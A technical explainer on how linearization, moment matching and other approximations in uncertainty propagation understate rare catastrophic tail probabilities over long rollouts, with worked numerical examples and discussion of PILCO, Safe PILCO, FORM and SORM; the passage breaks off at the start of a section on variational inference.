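# How approximate uncertainty propagation over long rollouts understates rare catastrophic outcomes

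## What is being approximated, and what is a tail probability?

Uncertainty propagation means calculating, step by step, how uncertainty about a system's present state turns into uncertainty about its later states. Engineers use it to judge whether a robot will keep clear of the people around it, or whether a bridge will stand through an earthquake. A rollout is one run of the system from start to end, simulated or real, and the number of steps in it, T, is the horizon. For safety, the quantity of interest is usually the small probability that a rollout ends in disaster. Exact calculation is seldom possible, so people approximate, and an approximation that describes typical rollouts well may still be badly wrong about the disastrous ones.

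Take a delivery robot that follows a painted line along a loading dock, with a drop on one side. Let Xₜ be its distance from the line after step t, in centimetres towards the drop. At each step the steering removes a tenth of the deviation, and bumps in the floor add a random nudge Wₜ. The nudges follow a bell curve (a normal or Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm:

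Xₜ₊₁ = 0.9 Xₜ + Wₜ

The robot falls if X exceeds 10.9 cm, the distance from the line to the edge. A fund that must close once its losses pass a limit has the same structure.

### The exact recursion

Write pₜ(x) for the probability density of the robot's position at step t, and p(y | x) for the transition law, the density of landing at y one step after being at x. Then

pₜ₊₁(y) = ∫ p(y | x) pₜ(x) dx

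The formula multiplies the chance that the robot is in each possible place now by the chance that it moves from there to y, then adds up the products. Applying the formula T times to the starting distribution gives the exact distribution at the horizon. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) sets up the same problem for buildings and aircraft, where the random input is ground shaking or turbulence.

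The integral is easy for the dock robot because a bell curve remains a bell curve when it passes through a linear rule and picks up bell-curve noise. *Propagation of Uncertainty with the Koopman Operator* (2024) identifies this linear-Gaussian case as the one with an exact solution. Only the variance needs tracking. It follows vₜ₊₁ = 0.81 vₜ + 1 and settles at 5.26, which gives a standard deviation of 2.29 cm. The edge is 4.75 standard deviations away, so at any late step the robot has about a one-in-a-million chance of being past it.

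Now suppose the steering motor has a limit, so that large deviations get proportionally less correction. The average next position becomes a nonlinear function f(x). The exponent inside the integral then contains (y − f(x))², which is no longer quadratic in x, and in general the integral has no formula. After one such step the distribution is no longer a bell curve, so its mean and variance no longer describe it completely, as *Zero-Order Optimization for Gaussian Process-based Model Predictive Control* (2022) notes. The one-step integral is also intractable in PILCO, a method for learning to control a machine from little data, once the current state is uncertain. In *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) therefore approximate the result with a bell curve at every step. Brute-force integration on a grid works only for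 very small systems, because with 100 grid points per coordinate, a robot with six coordinates needs 10¹² cells.

Three shortcuts are common. Linearization replaces the dynamics with their tangent at one point, so a bell curve stays a bell curve. Moment matching replaces each new distribution with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance. A single-peaked approximation uses any distribution with one peak, however many distinct futures there are. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) compared linearization, moment matching and a variant that works from a few chosen points in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, a review of learned models for control. The true distribution in their example had two peaks. All three methods got the mean right, but none could show the second peak.

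### Noise and ignorance

The nudges Wₜ are noise, since the floor supplies a new one at each step. The factor 0.9, by contrast, is a fixed property of the robot, and the operator may have it wrong. If a worn wheel means that the steering removes only a twentieth of the deviation per step, the standard deviation rises to 3.20 cm and the edge is only 3.40 standard deviations away. The chance of being past the edge at a late step is then about one in 3,000. An operator who thinks there is a 1% chance of a worn wheel should put the overall chance of being past the edge at roughly 4.3 in a million, and more than three quarters of that comes from the possibility of a worn wheel.

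Beck and Zuev treat the unknown parameters as another random input, drawn together with the noise for the whole rollout. PILCO treats uncertainty about the model as noise, which is convenient but ignores that a persistent model error stays the same throughout a rollout, unlike a passing disturbance such as a bump in the floor.

### Light and heavy tails

A tail probability is the chance that an outcome lies beyond a far threshold, here the threshold for catastrophe. The important property is how fast this probability shrinks as the threshold increases. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, for example as a negative power of the threshold. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) compares the tails of two distributions without an upper limit by dividing one tail probability by the other. If the ratio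 goes to zero as the threshold increases, the distribution in the denominator has the heavier tail.

The bell curve has a very light tail. Its one-in-10,000 outcome is only about 20% farther from the mean than its one-in-1,000 outcome, as Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) point out in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*. If the tail probability instead fell as the inverse cube of the threshold, the same tenfold drop in probability would require a threshold more than twice as far out.

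The table compares a bell curve with a distribution that has such a cubic tail (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), rescaled to the same mean and variance.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Chance of exceeding it, bell curve | Chance of exceeding it, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.69% |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 320 |
| 4.75 | 1 in a million | 1 in 530 |
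| 6 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,050 |

The heavy-tailed distribution has a slightly lower probability than the other of exceeding two standard deviations, but it is more than 1,800 times as likely to exceed 4.75, which is the distance to the edge in the dock robot example.

### Failing at a step and failing within the horizon

The one-in-a-million figure for the robot refers to a single step. But a fall is final, so the operator cares whether X crosses the edge at any step up to T. Beck and Zuev define failure as the event that the largest value over steps 0 to T exceeds the threshold. Engineers call this the first-passage problem, and it has no analytical solution even for a single linear oscillator under Gaussian shaking. The recursion gives the distribution at each step, but those distributions alone don't show how the values at different steps depend on each other.

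Over 1,000 steps, the one-in-a-million chances add up to at most one in a thousand. The true figure is somewhat lower, because a robot past the edge at one step is often still past it at the next, and the sum counts both steps. It is still hundreds of times the single-step chance. Without steering, the gap would be much smaller. A robot that wanders freely and reaches the edge is about equally likely to end up on either side, so the chance that it crosses at some point is about twice the chance that it is across at the end.

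de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, write the exact probability of a safe path as the chance of being safe at step 1, times the chance of being safe at step 2 given safety at step 1, and so on. Planners often ignore this conditioning on earlier safety. Janson and colleagues measured the resulting error for simulated robots steering around obstacles. In one two-dimensional layout, the true collision risk of the planned paths was about 1%, but adding up the risks at the individual waypoints gave about 23%, and treating the waypoints as independent gave about 20%. As the number of waypoints grows, the sum tends to infinity and the estimate that assumes independence tends to 100%, whatever the true risk. Using only the risk at the last step instead underestimates the risk of the whole path.

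### Plain Monte Carlo

Simulation avoids the integral. In plain Monte Carlo, an analyst runs n independent rollouts and estimates the probability as the fraction in which the event occurs. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Monte Carlo simulations for uncertainty propagation* recommends the method for strongly nonlinear models and for cases where the mean and variance are not enough. Monte Carlo handles failure within the horizon as easily as failure at one step, because the analyst only has to check whether each rollout fell off the dock. Beck and Zuev stress that its accuracy for a given probability does not depend on the number of dimensions or the shape of the failure region.

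Rarity is the weak point. If the true probability is p, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is about

1/√(np)

The product np is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% requires about a hundred failures. If p is one in a million, a million rollouts give a relative error of 100%, and reducing it to 10% takes a hundred million rollouts. At one second per rollout, that is over three years of computing. For a probability of one in a billion, *Rare-Event Simulation of Outage Probability in GSC/MRC Systems under Rician Fading* (2025), a study of failures in radio links, gives 1.54 × 10¹² as the number of samples needed to be within 5% of the true value with 95% confidence. The same formula gives 1.54 × 10⁹ samples for a probability of one in a million.

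With far fewer rollouts, the estimate is usually exactly zero, as *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) observes. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each rollout, 10,000 rollouts will contain no failures 99% of the time. In the remaining 1%, at least one failure occurs and the estimated probability is at least a hundred times too high. The method is unbiased only because these rare, large overestimates balance the many zeros.

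Observing no failures does put an upper limit on p. The chance of no failures in n rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. This gives the rule of three, under which the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure probability is about 3/n after zero failures in n independent trials. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. They took it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Ten thousand rollouts without a failure support a limit of 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times one in a million. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million rollouts without a failure. Even then, the limit applies to the simulator that produced the rollouts, and it holds for the real system only as far as the simulator is accurate.

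The limit is also easy to misuse as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations. After 10,000 clean rollouts, the observed fraction is zero and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000. A Bayesian who starts by treating all values of p as equally likely gets an average of about 1 in 10,000. None of these figures shows whether the system fails once in a million rollouts or once in a billion.

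### Why ordinary accuracy says little about the tail

Forecasters commonly check a forecast by its average error and by whether its 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time. Suppose the world follows the heavy-tailed distribution in the table and the forecaster issues the bell curve. The two have the same mean, so no other central prediction would have a lower average squared error. The bell curve's 95% interval contains the outcome 95.7% of the time, close to the intended rate. Yet the event that the forecaster calls one in a million happens about once in 530 trials. The interval check cannot detect this because it counts every outcome outside the interval as one miss, whether it is just outside or ten times as far away.

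Checking every central interval, not just the 95% one, is a stricter test, but it can still miss errors when the forecast changes from case to case, because errors in opposite directions may cancel. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who is randomly too high or too low, yet whose central intervals all have the right coverage. The paper proposes a separate test for the tail, which checks whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as forecast and whether they exceed it by as much as forecast. Both checks are needed because a forecaster can get the frequency of large outcomes right on average and still underestimate their size, as another of the paper's examples shows.

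Many forecasters use proper scoring rules, which are penalties that are lowest on average for a forecaster who reports the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that these rules cannot reliably distinguish distributions with different tails. If a small share of a heavy-tailed distribution is mixed into the true one, the expected score worsens by an amount that shrinks to zero with the share. Yet for any share above zero, the added part dominates the probability of sufficiently extreme outcomes. Rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes have the same defect.

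The theorem concerns the shape of the tail in the limit. The probability of crossing a fixed threshold is a more tractable target, and forecasts of it can be scored directly. However, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that rare events can demand large samples even when a suitable score exists. Suppose a disaster has a true probability of one in a million, and one forecast gives that probability while another gives one in a billion. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. Under this score, the correct forecast is better by an average of six millionths per trial, but all of that advantage comes from trials in which the disaster occurs. In every other trial, the wrong forecast scores better by about one millionth. In a test of 10,000 trials, there is a 99% chance that the disaster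 never occurs, in which case the forecast that is wrong by a factor of a thousand gets the better total score, by about a hundredth of a point.

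## What does linearization lose over many steps?

Linearization replaces a nonlinear system's dynamics with their tangent at one point, so that the bell-curve arithmetic used for the dock robot can be applied. The error from one step is often small, but over many steps it can change a tail probability by many orders of magnitude, because the rollouts that end in disaster usually stray far from that point.

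### The linearized covariance recursion

Let the state follow Xₜ₊₁ = f(Xₜ, Wₜ), where the noise Wₜ has mean zero and covariance Q (covariance is the matrix version of variance). Setting the noise to zero gives a nominal path, mₜ₊₁ = f(mₜ, 0), which the method uses as the mean. Write eₜ = Xₜ − mₜ for the deviation from this path. Expanding f around the path gives

eₜ₊₁ = Aₜeₜ + BₜWₜ + rₜ

Here Aₜ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, and Bₜ contains the derivatives with respect to the noise, both evaluated on the nominal path. The remainder rₜ contains everything else, starting with the second-order terms in e², eW and W².

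Linearization sets rₜ to zero. A bell curve then stays a bell curve, and its covariance Vₜ follows

Vₜ₊₁ = AₜVₜAₜᵀ + BₜQBₜᵀ

The Jacobian appears on both sides of Vₜ for the same reason that doubling a quantity quadruples its variance.

Over a rollout of T steps, a shock at step s is multiplied by the Jacobians of all later steps, and so is the remainder that linearization drops at step s. With a Jacobian of 0.9, as for the dock robot, about 0.5% of an error is left after 50 steps. With a Jacobian of 1 the error stays the same size, and with 1.05 it grows about 130-fold in 100 steps.

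Linearization can understate the risk even when the Jacobian on the nominal path is small. If the dock robot's motor can correct at most half a centimetre per step, the steering still removes a tenth of the deviation near the line, so linearization still puts the chance of being past the edge at one in a million. The actual chance is tens of times higher, because the linear approximation leaves out the motor's limit.

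### A quantity that grows by multiplication

Consider a quantity that starts at 1 and changes by a random percentage at each step:

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ exp(0.1Wₜ)

The noise is standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so a typical step changes X by up to about 10%. Disaster here means that X is above 10 after 100 steps. We can calculate its probability exactly because the exponents add up. Their total has mean 0 and variance 100 × 0.01 = 1, and X exceeds 10 when the total exceeds ln 10 (about 2.303), which has a probability of 1.07%.

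In the linearized version, the nominal path stays at 1, the Jacobian is 1, and each step adds 0.01 to the variance. After 100 steps, the predicted distribution of X is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The threshold is nine standard deviations above the mean, so the predicted probability of exceeding it is about 1 in 10¹⁹. The curve also gives a 16% chance that X is negative, even though X cannot be negative.

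Expanding a single step shows what went missing:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + 0.1Wₜ + 0.1eₜWₜ + 0.005Wₜ² + …

Linearization keeps the first two terms. The dropped W² term raises X by 0.005 per step on average, which compounds to bring the true mean to 1.65. The dropped eₜWₜ term averages zero, but it makes the shocks proportional to the current size of X. Once X has reached 5, this term is four times as large as the noise term that linearization keeps. So to reach 10 in 100 steps, shocks must average only 0.23 standard deviations per step in the real system, but 0.9 in the linearized one.

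Keeping the second-order terms reduces the error, but the approximation still understates the tail. *Gaussian mixture Taylor approximations of risk measures constrained by PDEs* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for the mean and variance with and without these terms. For the final value of X as a function of all 100 shocks, including them raises the mean from 1 to 1.5 and the variance from 1 to 1.5. The true values are 1.65 and 4.67. The quadratic approximation puts the chance of exceeding 10 at 0.04%, which is still 27 times too low. Luo and colleagues explain that such expansions are accurate only near the point of expansion, so the error depends on how much probability lies far from it. They therefore split a wide bell curve into several narrower ones and expand around the centre of each.

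After 25 steps, the true chance that X exceeds 10 is about 2 in a million, and the linearized estimate is about 10⁻⁷². Both are smaller than at 100 steps because X has had less time to grow. To isolate the effect of the horizon on the error, the table uses a different threshold for each horizon, set so that the true chance of exceeding it is always 1.07%.

| Steps | Threshold | Linearized chance of exceeding it | Linearized chance of a negative value |
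|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.48% | less than 10⁻²³ |
| 25 | 3.16 | 1 in 130,000 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 10¹⁹ | 16% |

For equally rare events in the upper tail, linearization underestimates the probability by a factor of about 2 after one step, 1,400 after 25 steps and 10¹⁷ after 100. It overestimates the probability of events in the lower tail. The true chance that X ends below 0.1 is also 1.07%, but the linearized curve gives 18%.

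### Where the method is standard

The extended Kalman filter, a common way of tracking a vehicle from noisy measurements, uses the linearized recursion between measurements. Each measurement moves the expansion point back towards the true state, so the error seldom has 100 steps to build up. A forecast made days ahead, such as whether two satellites will collide, has no measurements along the way to correct it.

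Model predictive control falls between these cases. The controller plans a few dozen steps ahead, carries out the first action, measures the state and plans again. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger used the linearized recursion to race miniature cars in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017), with a controller that had to act every 20 milliseconds. They describe their approximations as quick to compute and practical "at the cost of strict guarantees".

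In a second test, on a simulated underwater vehicle, Hewing and colleagues kept the forecast two standard deviations away from each limit, which for a bell curve means a 2.3% chance of crossing it. In the growth example, a limit two linearized standard deviations above the mean has a true chance of 8% of being exceeded after 25 steps, and 14% after 100. The error therefore affects fairly common events as well as one-in-a-million ones, although feedback and frequent replanning make a controlled vehicle a much milder case than unchecked growth.

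Scampicchio and colleagues describe a related problem in controllers that assume the model's errors are bounded. The assumption is reasonable one step ahead but fails over several steps, so these controllers cannot guarantee that the constraints hold at all times with a stated probability.

Spacecraft planners still use linearization. *MASTO* (2026), a method for planning trajectories that allow for missed engine burns, linearizes the dynamics, solves the simpler problem and repeats the process around the improved plan. *Intrinsic Stochastic Successive Convexification on SE(3) for Chance Constrained 6-DOF Rendezvous* (2026), on docking manoeuvres, also replaces the safety limit with its tangent at the planned state. Repeating the linearization improves the plan, but each approximation is still centred on the plan rather than on the states where failures occur.

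Koh, Bang and Han (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds*, measured the error for a simulated lander descending through a corridor in 25 steps. The planner had to keep the chance of violating each limit below 5% at every step. A linearized planner forecast a violation rate that peaked at 21.1%, already above the target, and the actual rate in 5,000 simulated descents reached 40.3%. The forecast peak was about half the actual one, but these violations were common and came from one simulated system, so the result does not show how the method performs for rare failures.

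Koh and colleagues' alternative bounds the remainder instead of dropping it. It reduced violations to 0.04% with about the same control effort. Their proof assumes that the remainder's unknown coefficients do not depend on the state, but they acknowledge that these coefficients do depend on it in the exact expansion.

### Changing coordinates

For the growth example there is a simple repair. Let Yₜ be the logarithm of Xₜ. The rule becomes

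Yₜ₊₁ = Yₜ + 0.1Wₜ

The equation for Y = ln X is linear, so the remainder is zero and the recursion is exact. The standard deviation of Y after 100 steps is 1, the threshold is ln 10, and the chance of exceeding it is 1.07%. X can no longer be negative. The same recursion with the same noise gives probabilities that differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, depending only on whether the analyst works with X or its logarithm.

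The repair requires coordinates in which the dynamics are linear and the noise follows a bell curve, and for most systems no one knows of any. Even a small change can rule out the logarithm. For example, adding a fixed inflow of 0.1 to X at each step makes the rule for Y nonlinear again.

### Linearizing at the most likely failure

Another repair still linearizes, but at a different point. Structural engineers faced the same problem when estimating the chance that a load exceeds a structure's strength. Cornell's 1969 method, as described in *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012), linearized the safety margin at the mean of the inputs and divided the margin's mean by its standard deviation. For the growth example this gives 9, the same misleading distance as before. In 1974 Hasofer and Lind proposed measuring the distance to the failure boundary itself,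 which led to the first-order reliability method (FORM). *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) counts FORM among the most important foundations of modern design codes.

*Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) describes the steps. The analyst first converts the random inputs into independent standard normal variables, whose joint probability density falls with distance from the origin. An optimization then finds the most likely failure point, which is the one closest to the origin. Finally, the analyst replaces the failure boundary with its tangent plane at that point. If the point is a distance β from the origin, the estimated failure probability is Φ(−β), the chance that a standard normal variable is below −β.

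The inputs in the growth example are the 100 shocks, and failure means that they add up to at least 23.03. The failure point closest to the origin has a shock of 0.2303 at every step. Its distance from the origin is √(100 × 0.2303²) = 2.303, so the probability of failure is Φ(−2.303), or 1.07%. This probability is exact because the failure boundary is a flat plane in these coordinates. The tangent at this point is a very poor description of X overall, since it gives a bell curve with mean −13 and standard deviation 10. It is accurate only at the threshold, which is enough for this calculation.

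For a long rollout, the failure point is a sequence of shocks, so the method also shows how the system is most likely to fail. *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (Schorlepp, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested a version with a second-order correction on a small nonlinear system with random forcing. About 12 million simulations produced 100 extreme events, which put the probability between 6.7 and 10.0 in a million with 95% confidence. The calculation from the most likely path to such an event gave 8.9 in a million without sampling.

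### Curved boundaries

FORM is exact only if the boundary is flat. If the failure region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the whole region lies beyond the tangent plane, so the estimate is an upper bound, as *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (2020) notes. If the boundary bends around the typical outcomes, some failures lie on the near side of the plane and the estimate is too low.

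The second-order reliability method, SORM, corrects for this. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) traces the usual formula to Breitung in 1984. It multiplies Φ(−β) by a factor

1/√(1 − βκ)

for each direction along the boundary, where κ is the curvature in that direction, positive if the boundary bends towards the origin.

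The second-order correction may be small when there are few inputs. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) applied first- and second-order methods to a five-node electricity network with six uncertain loads. In the rarest case, the reference probability was 1.64 × 10⁻¹⁰. The first-order method gave 1.43 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 13% too low, and the second-order method gave 1.56 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 5% too low.

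A long rollout has many more directions, and slight curvatures add up. Suppose each step of the growth example multiplies X by 1 + 0.1Wₜ instead of exp(0.1Wₜ). For a typical shock the two factors differ by only half a percent, but the true chance of ending above 10 falls to about 0.25%. FORM gives 0.99%, about four times the true value. The boundary curves slightly away from the origin in 99 directions. Breitung's formula lowers the estimate by about 1% for each direction, which brings it down to 0.33%. The rest of the gap remains because the formula becomes exact only in the limit of very rare failures.

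In *Scalability of the second-order reliability method for stochastic differential equations*, Schorlepp and Grafke (2025) argue that a large number of dimensions is not in itself an obstacle to SORM, although they say many reliability engineers consider the method hopeless for problems with many dimensions and strong nonlinearity. In a continuous-time version of the growth example, they found that using only the largest curvatures gives the wrong answer because the many tiny ones also matter. Their formula accounts for the tiny ones collectively. Their results for a predator-prey model support their argument. The second-order calculation gave a 1.85 in 10,000 chance of a prey boom, within the range of 1.6 to 2.3 in 10,000 estimated from 520,000 simulations. They still recommend the method as a first step, not as a replacement for sampling, because a complicated failure region can make it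 inaccurate.

### Several ways to fail

A single tangent plane accounts only for failures near one point. In the original growth example, if ending below 0.1 also counts as a disaster, there are two equally close failure points, and the true probability is 2.1%, twice what a plane at either point gives. If the disaster is instead exceeding 10 at any of the 100 steps, the probability is about 1.8%, compared with 1.07% when only the last step counts.

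These errors are modest, but they can be enormous when failure points surround the origin. Suppose a part wears in proportion to the square of each shock and breaks if the squares of 100 standard normal shocks add up to more than 150. The chance of this is just under 1 in 1,000. The failure boundary is a sphere of radius 12.2, and replacing it with the tangent plane at any one point gives an estimate of about 1 in 10³⁴. The second-order correction also fails, because 1 − βκ is zero in every direction and the formula divides by it.

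Even when there is a single closest failure point, the optimization still has to find it. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* notes that the search assumes the safety margin shrinks steadily towards the most likely failure. Schorlepp and colleagues started their search from several places and kept the closest result, which worked in their examples but doesn't guarantee finding the closest point. If the search stops at a more distant failure point, β is too large and the estimate leaves out the most likely way to fail.

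## What is lost when each step is replaced by one bell curve?

Moment matching is less crude than linearization, because it averages over the whole current bell curve instead of following a tangent at one point. In the growth example, this raises the estimated chance of ending above 10 from 1 in 10¹⁹ to about 1 in 18,000. The true chance is 1.07%, so the estimate is still about 190 times too low. A bell curve keeps only a distribution's centre and width, so it loses any lopsidedness and any split into separate groups of futures, which rare disasters often depend on.

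### How PILCO carries uncertainty forward

PILCO learns its model of a machine from recorded movements using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that treats the unknown dynamics as a random function and narrows the possibilities as data come in. For an exactly known state x, the model predicts the next state as a bell curve with mean m(x) and variance v(x). The variance is small near the recorded data and larger farther away.

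After the first step, the current state is itself uncertain. PILCO then repeats three operations until the horizon:

1. Take the bell curve for the current state Xₜ, with mean μₜ and variance Σₜ.
2. Calculate the mean and variance of the next state: μₜ₊₁ = E[m(Xₜ)] and Σₜ₊₁ = E[v(Xₜ)] + Var[m(Xₜ)].
3. Discard the actual distribution of the next state and continue with the bell curve that has this mean and variance.

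In the variance formula, E[v(Xₜ)] is the average uncertainty of a one-step prediction, and Var[m(Xₜ)] measures how much the predictions differ between possible current states. Both can be calculated exactly because the predicted change in state is a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps, one for each recorded movement, and averaging such a bump over a bell curve is a standard integral. Amadio, Dalla Libera and colleagues (2021) point out in *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application* that these calculations require a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel. Deisenroth and colleagues also tried linearizing the model's mean prediction, but warn that this can make the predicted distribution too narrow.

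PILCO uses these forecasts to choose a controller with a low expected cost. In its standard test, a motorised cart must swing a hanging pole upright and balance it, and the cost at each step lies between 0 and 1. A disaster with a probability of 0.1% can therefore change the expected cost of a step by at most 0.001. PILCO can learn an excellent controller from forecasts that leave out the disaster, so its success is little evidence that its tail probabilities are right.

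### Exact moments and a wrong tail

The growth example is unusually favourable to moment matching. The next mean depends only on the current mean, and the next mean square only on the current mean square, so both stay exact for all 100 steps. The matched bell curve has the correct final mean of 1.65 and the correct variance of 4.67, but it gives a 22% chance that X is negative and far too small a chance that X exceeds 10. Half of the actual rollouts end below 1, and a few end very high. If the threshold for each rollout length is set so that X actually exceeds it 1.07% of the time, moment matching underestimates that probability by a factor of 1.8 after one step, 27 after 25 steps and 190 after 100.

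If a distribution has a mean of 1.65 and a variance of 4.67, its chance of exceeding 10 can be anything from zero to 6.3%. A bell curve puts that chance at 1 in 18,000, but the mean and variance alone are no reason to prefer that value to any other in the range.

In most nonlinear systems, the calculated mean and variance are wrong from the second step onwards. Suppose the next state depends on the square of the current one. The next state's variance then depends on the average fourth power of the current state, which the current mean and variance do not determine. PILCO calculates this average as if the current state followed the bell curve, so the result is exact for the bell curve but not for the distribution it replaced.

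### A rare branch

Suppose a delivery drone is due to land on a pad. In 99.9% of futures it ends up, on average, at the pad. In the other 0.1% it loses radio contact and ends up, on average, about 100 metres away. Within each group the position has a standard deviation of 1 metre. Ending up more than 50 metres from the pad counts as a disaster.

The mean position is 0.1 metres and the variance is

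1 + 0.999 × 0.001 × 100² = 10.99

The matched bell curve therefore has a standard deviation of 3.3 metres. The disaster threshold is 15 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated chance of disaster is about 2 × 10⁻⁵¹, while the true chance is 0.1%.

The error depends strongly on how rare the distant group is:

| True chance of being more than 50 m out | Standard deviation of the matched curve | Chance according to the matched curve |
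|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 m | 50% |
| 10% | 30 m | 9.1% |
| 1% | 10 m | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.1% | 3.3 m | about 2 × 10⁻⁵¹ |

A rarer branch widens the curve less, so the fixed threshold lies more standard deviations from the mean. For a small branch probability p, that distance is about 1/(2√p) standard deviations, and the estimated risk shrinks roughly as exp(−1/(8p)). Moment matching therefore gets a 10% risk nearly right but underestimates a 1% risk by a factor of about 20,000. At nearer thresholds it can overestimate the risk, because the widened curve puts probability in the empty space between the groups.

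The error grows at the next step. Suppose the autopilot returns the drone to the pad from anywhere within 50 metres, while a drone farther out stays near 100 metres. The true distribution does not change, because 0.1% of drones are still lost. But practically all of the matched curve lies within 50 metres, so the calculation returns all of it to the pad. The new bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 metre and gives a chance of disaster of about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵. Its variance is 1, while the true variance is still about 11, which the first bell curve matched. No later step can recover the lost branch.

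### A predicted variance that shrinks to nothing

*Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes* (Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this kind of failure in an experiment. The experiment starts with a case that suits moment matching, a one-dimensional system whose state follows a bell curve at every step. Almost all of the 100 random 10-step rollouts drawn from the learned model stayed within two predicted standard deviations of the mean, as they should.

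Their second system follows the rule

h(x) = sign(x) x⁴ if |x| < 1, and h(x) = x otherwise

A state between −1 and 1 moves rapidly towards zero, for example from 0.9 to 0.66, then 0.19, then 0.001. A state beyond 1 or −1 stays where it is. Polymenakos and colleagues trained a Gaussian process on data from this system and started rollouts from bell curves with variances between 0.1 and 0.6. At the smallest variance, nearly all rollouts went to zero. As the variance increased, more rollouts started beyond 1 or −1 and stayed there, but the variance predicted by moment matching still shrank to almost nothing.

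Under this rule, if the start is centred on zero with a variance of 0.6, about 20% of rollouts begin beyond 1 or −1 and never move. The true variance settles at about 0.39. Moment matching gets the variance after the first step right, at 0.45, but then replaces the distribution with a bell curve centred on zero. This curve has too little probability beyond 1 and −1 because it moves some of the stationary rollouts' probability into the region where states shrink. The error repeats at each later step, so the predicted variance falls from 0.45 to 0.29, 0.13, 0.02 and 0.00002. By the fifth step, the forecast puts the system at zero with near certainty, although about 20% of rollouts are still beyond 1 or −1.

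The event that the approximation misses in this experiment is common. Polymenakos and colleagues chose the dynamics so that the predicted variance would inevitably shrink, so the result shows that the failure can occur, but not how often it does in practice. However, the conditions that produce it are ordinary. Any controller that corrects small deviations but cannot recover from large ones has a similar structure, including the dock robot's once its motor reaches its limit.

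### A safety check built on the bell curve

The experiment bears directly on Safe PILCO, a version of PILCO that tries to avoid accidents even while it is learning. Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, added a check that a new controller must pass before it runs on the real system. From the moment-matched bell curve at each step, the program calculates the probability q(xₜ) that the state is in the safe region, then multiplies these:

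Q = q(x₁) × q(x₂) × … × q(x_T)

In their experiments, the controller could run only if Q was above 0.9. Otherwise, the program gave safety more weight and searched for another controller. Taking the product also treats the steps as independent. Janson and colleagues measured the error from this shortcut for planned paths.

In a simulated road junction, where one car had to cross without hitting another, Safe PILCO had 30 collisions in 526 trials, or 5.7%. PILCO with a fixed, weak penalty for unsafe states had 614 in 720. On a harder task with a simulated swimming robot, an average of one episode in ten violated the limits, exactly the permitted rate. The check therefore worked reasonably well for risks of around 10%, where the matched curve in the drone example is also nearly right. These results are little evidence of how well the check works for risks of one in a thousand or one in a million.

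Polymenakos and colleagues warn in their 2019 paper that moment matching can underestimate uncertainty, so controllers that violate the constraints can pass the check. They recommend replacing the estimate with a guaranteed bound. They base this warning on the shrinking variance, not on an example of a controller that passed the check and then failed.

Whether the check catches a problem depends partly on when the limits apply. Suppose, with the same rule and starting distribution, that every state beyond 1 or −1 is unsafe at every step. The first few bell curves still extend past those limits, so the check catches the problem. Multiplying the predicted probabilities of safety at each step gives about an 81% chance that the rollout is safe, close to the true 80%, and the controller fails. If the only requirement is instead to be within 0.5 of zero at the fifth step, the predicted probability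 of success is practically 100% and the controller passes, although about 20% of rollouts fail. A long horizon makes this worse if the dangerous consequences come late, because the forecast has more steps in which to lose the branch that leads to them.

*SafePILCO* (2020) later made the procedure available as a software tool that keeps PILCO's analytic calculations.

### Other approximations with one peak

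A different single-peaked approximation does not even keep the variance. In variational inference, an analyst chooses from a family of simple distributions q the one that is closest to the true distribution p, usually by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)) dx

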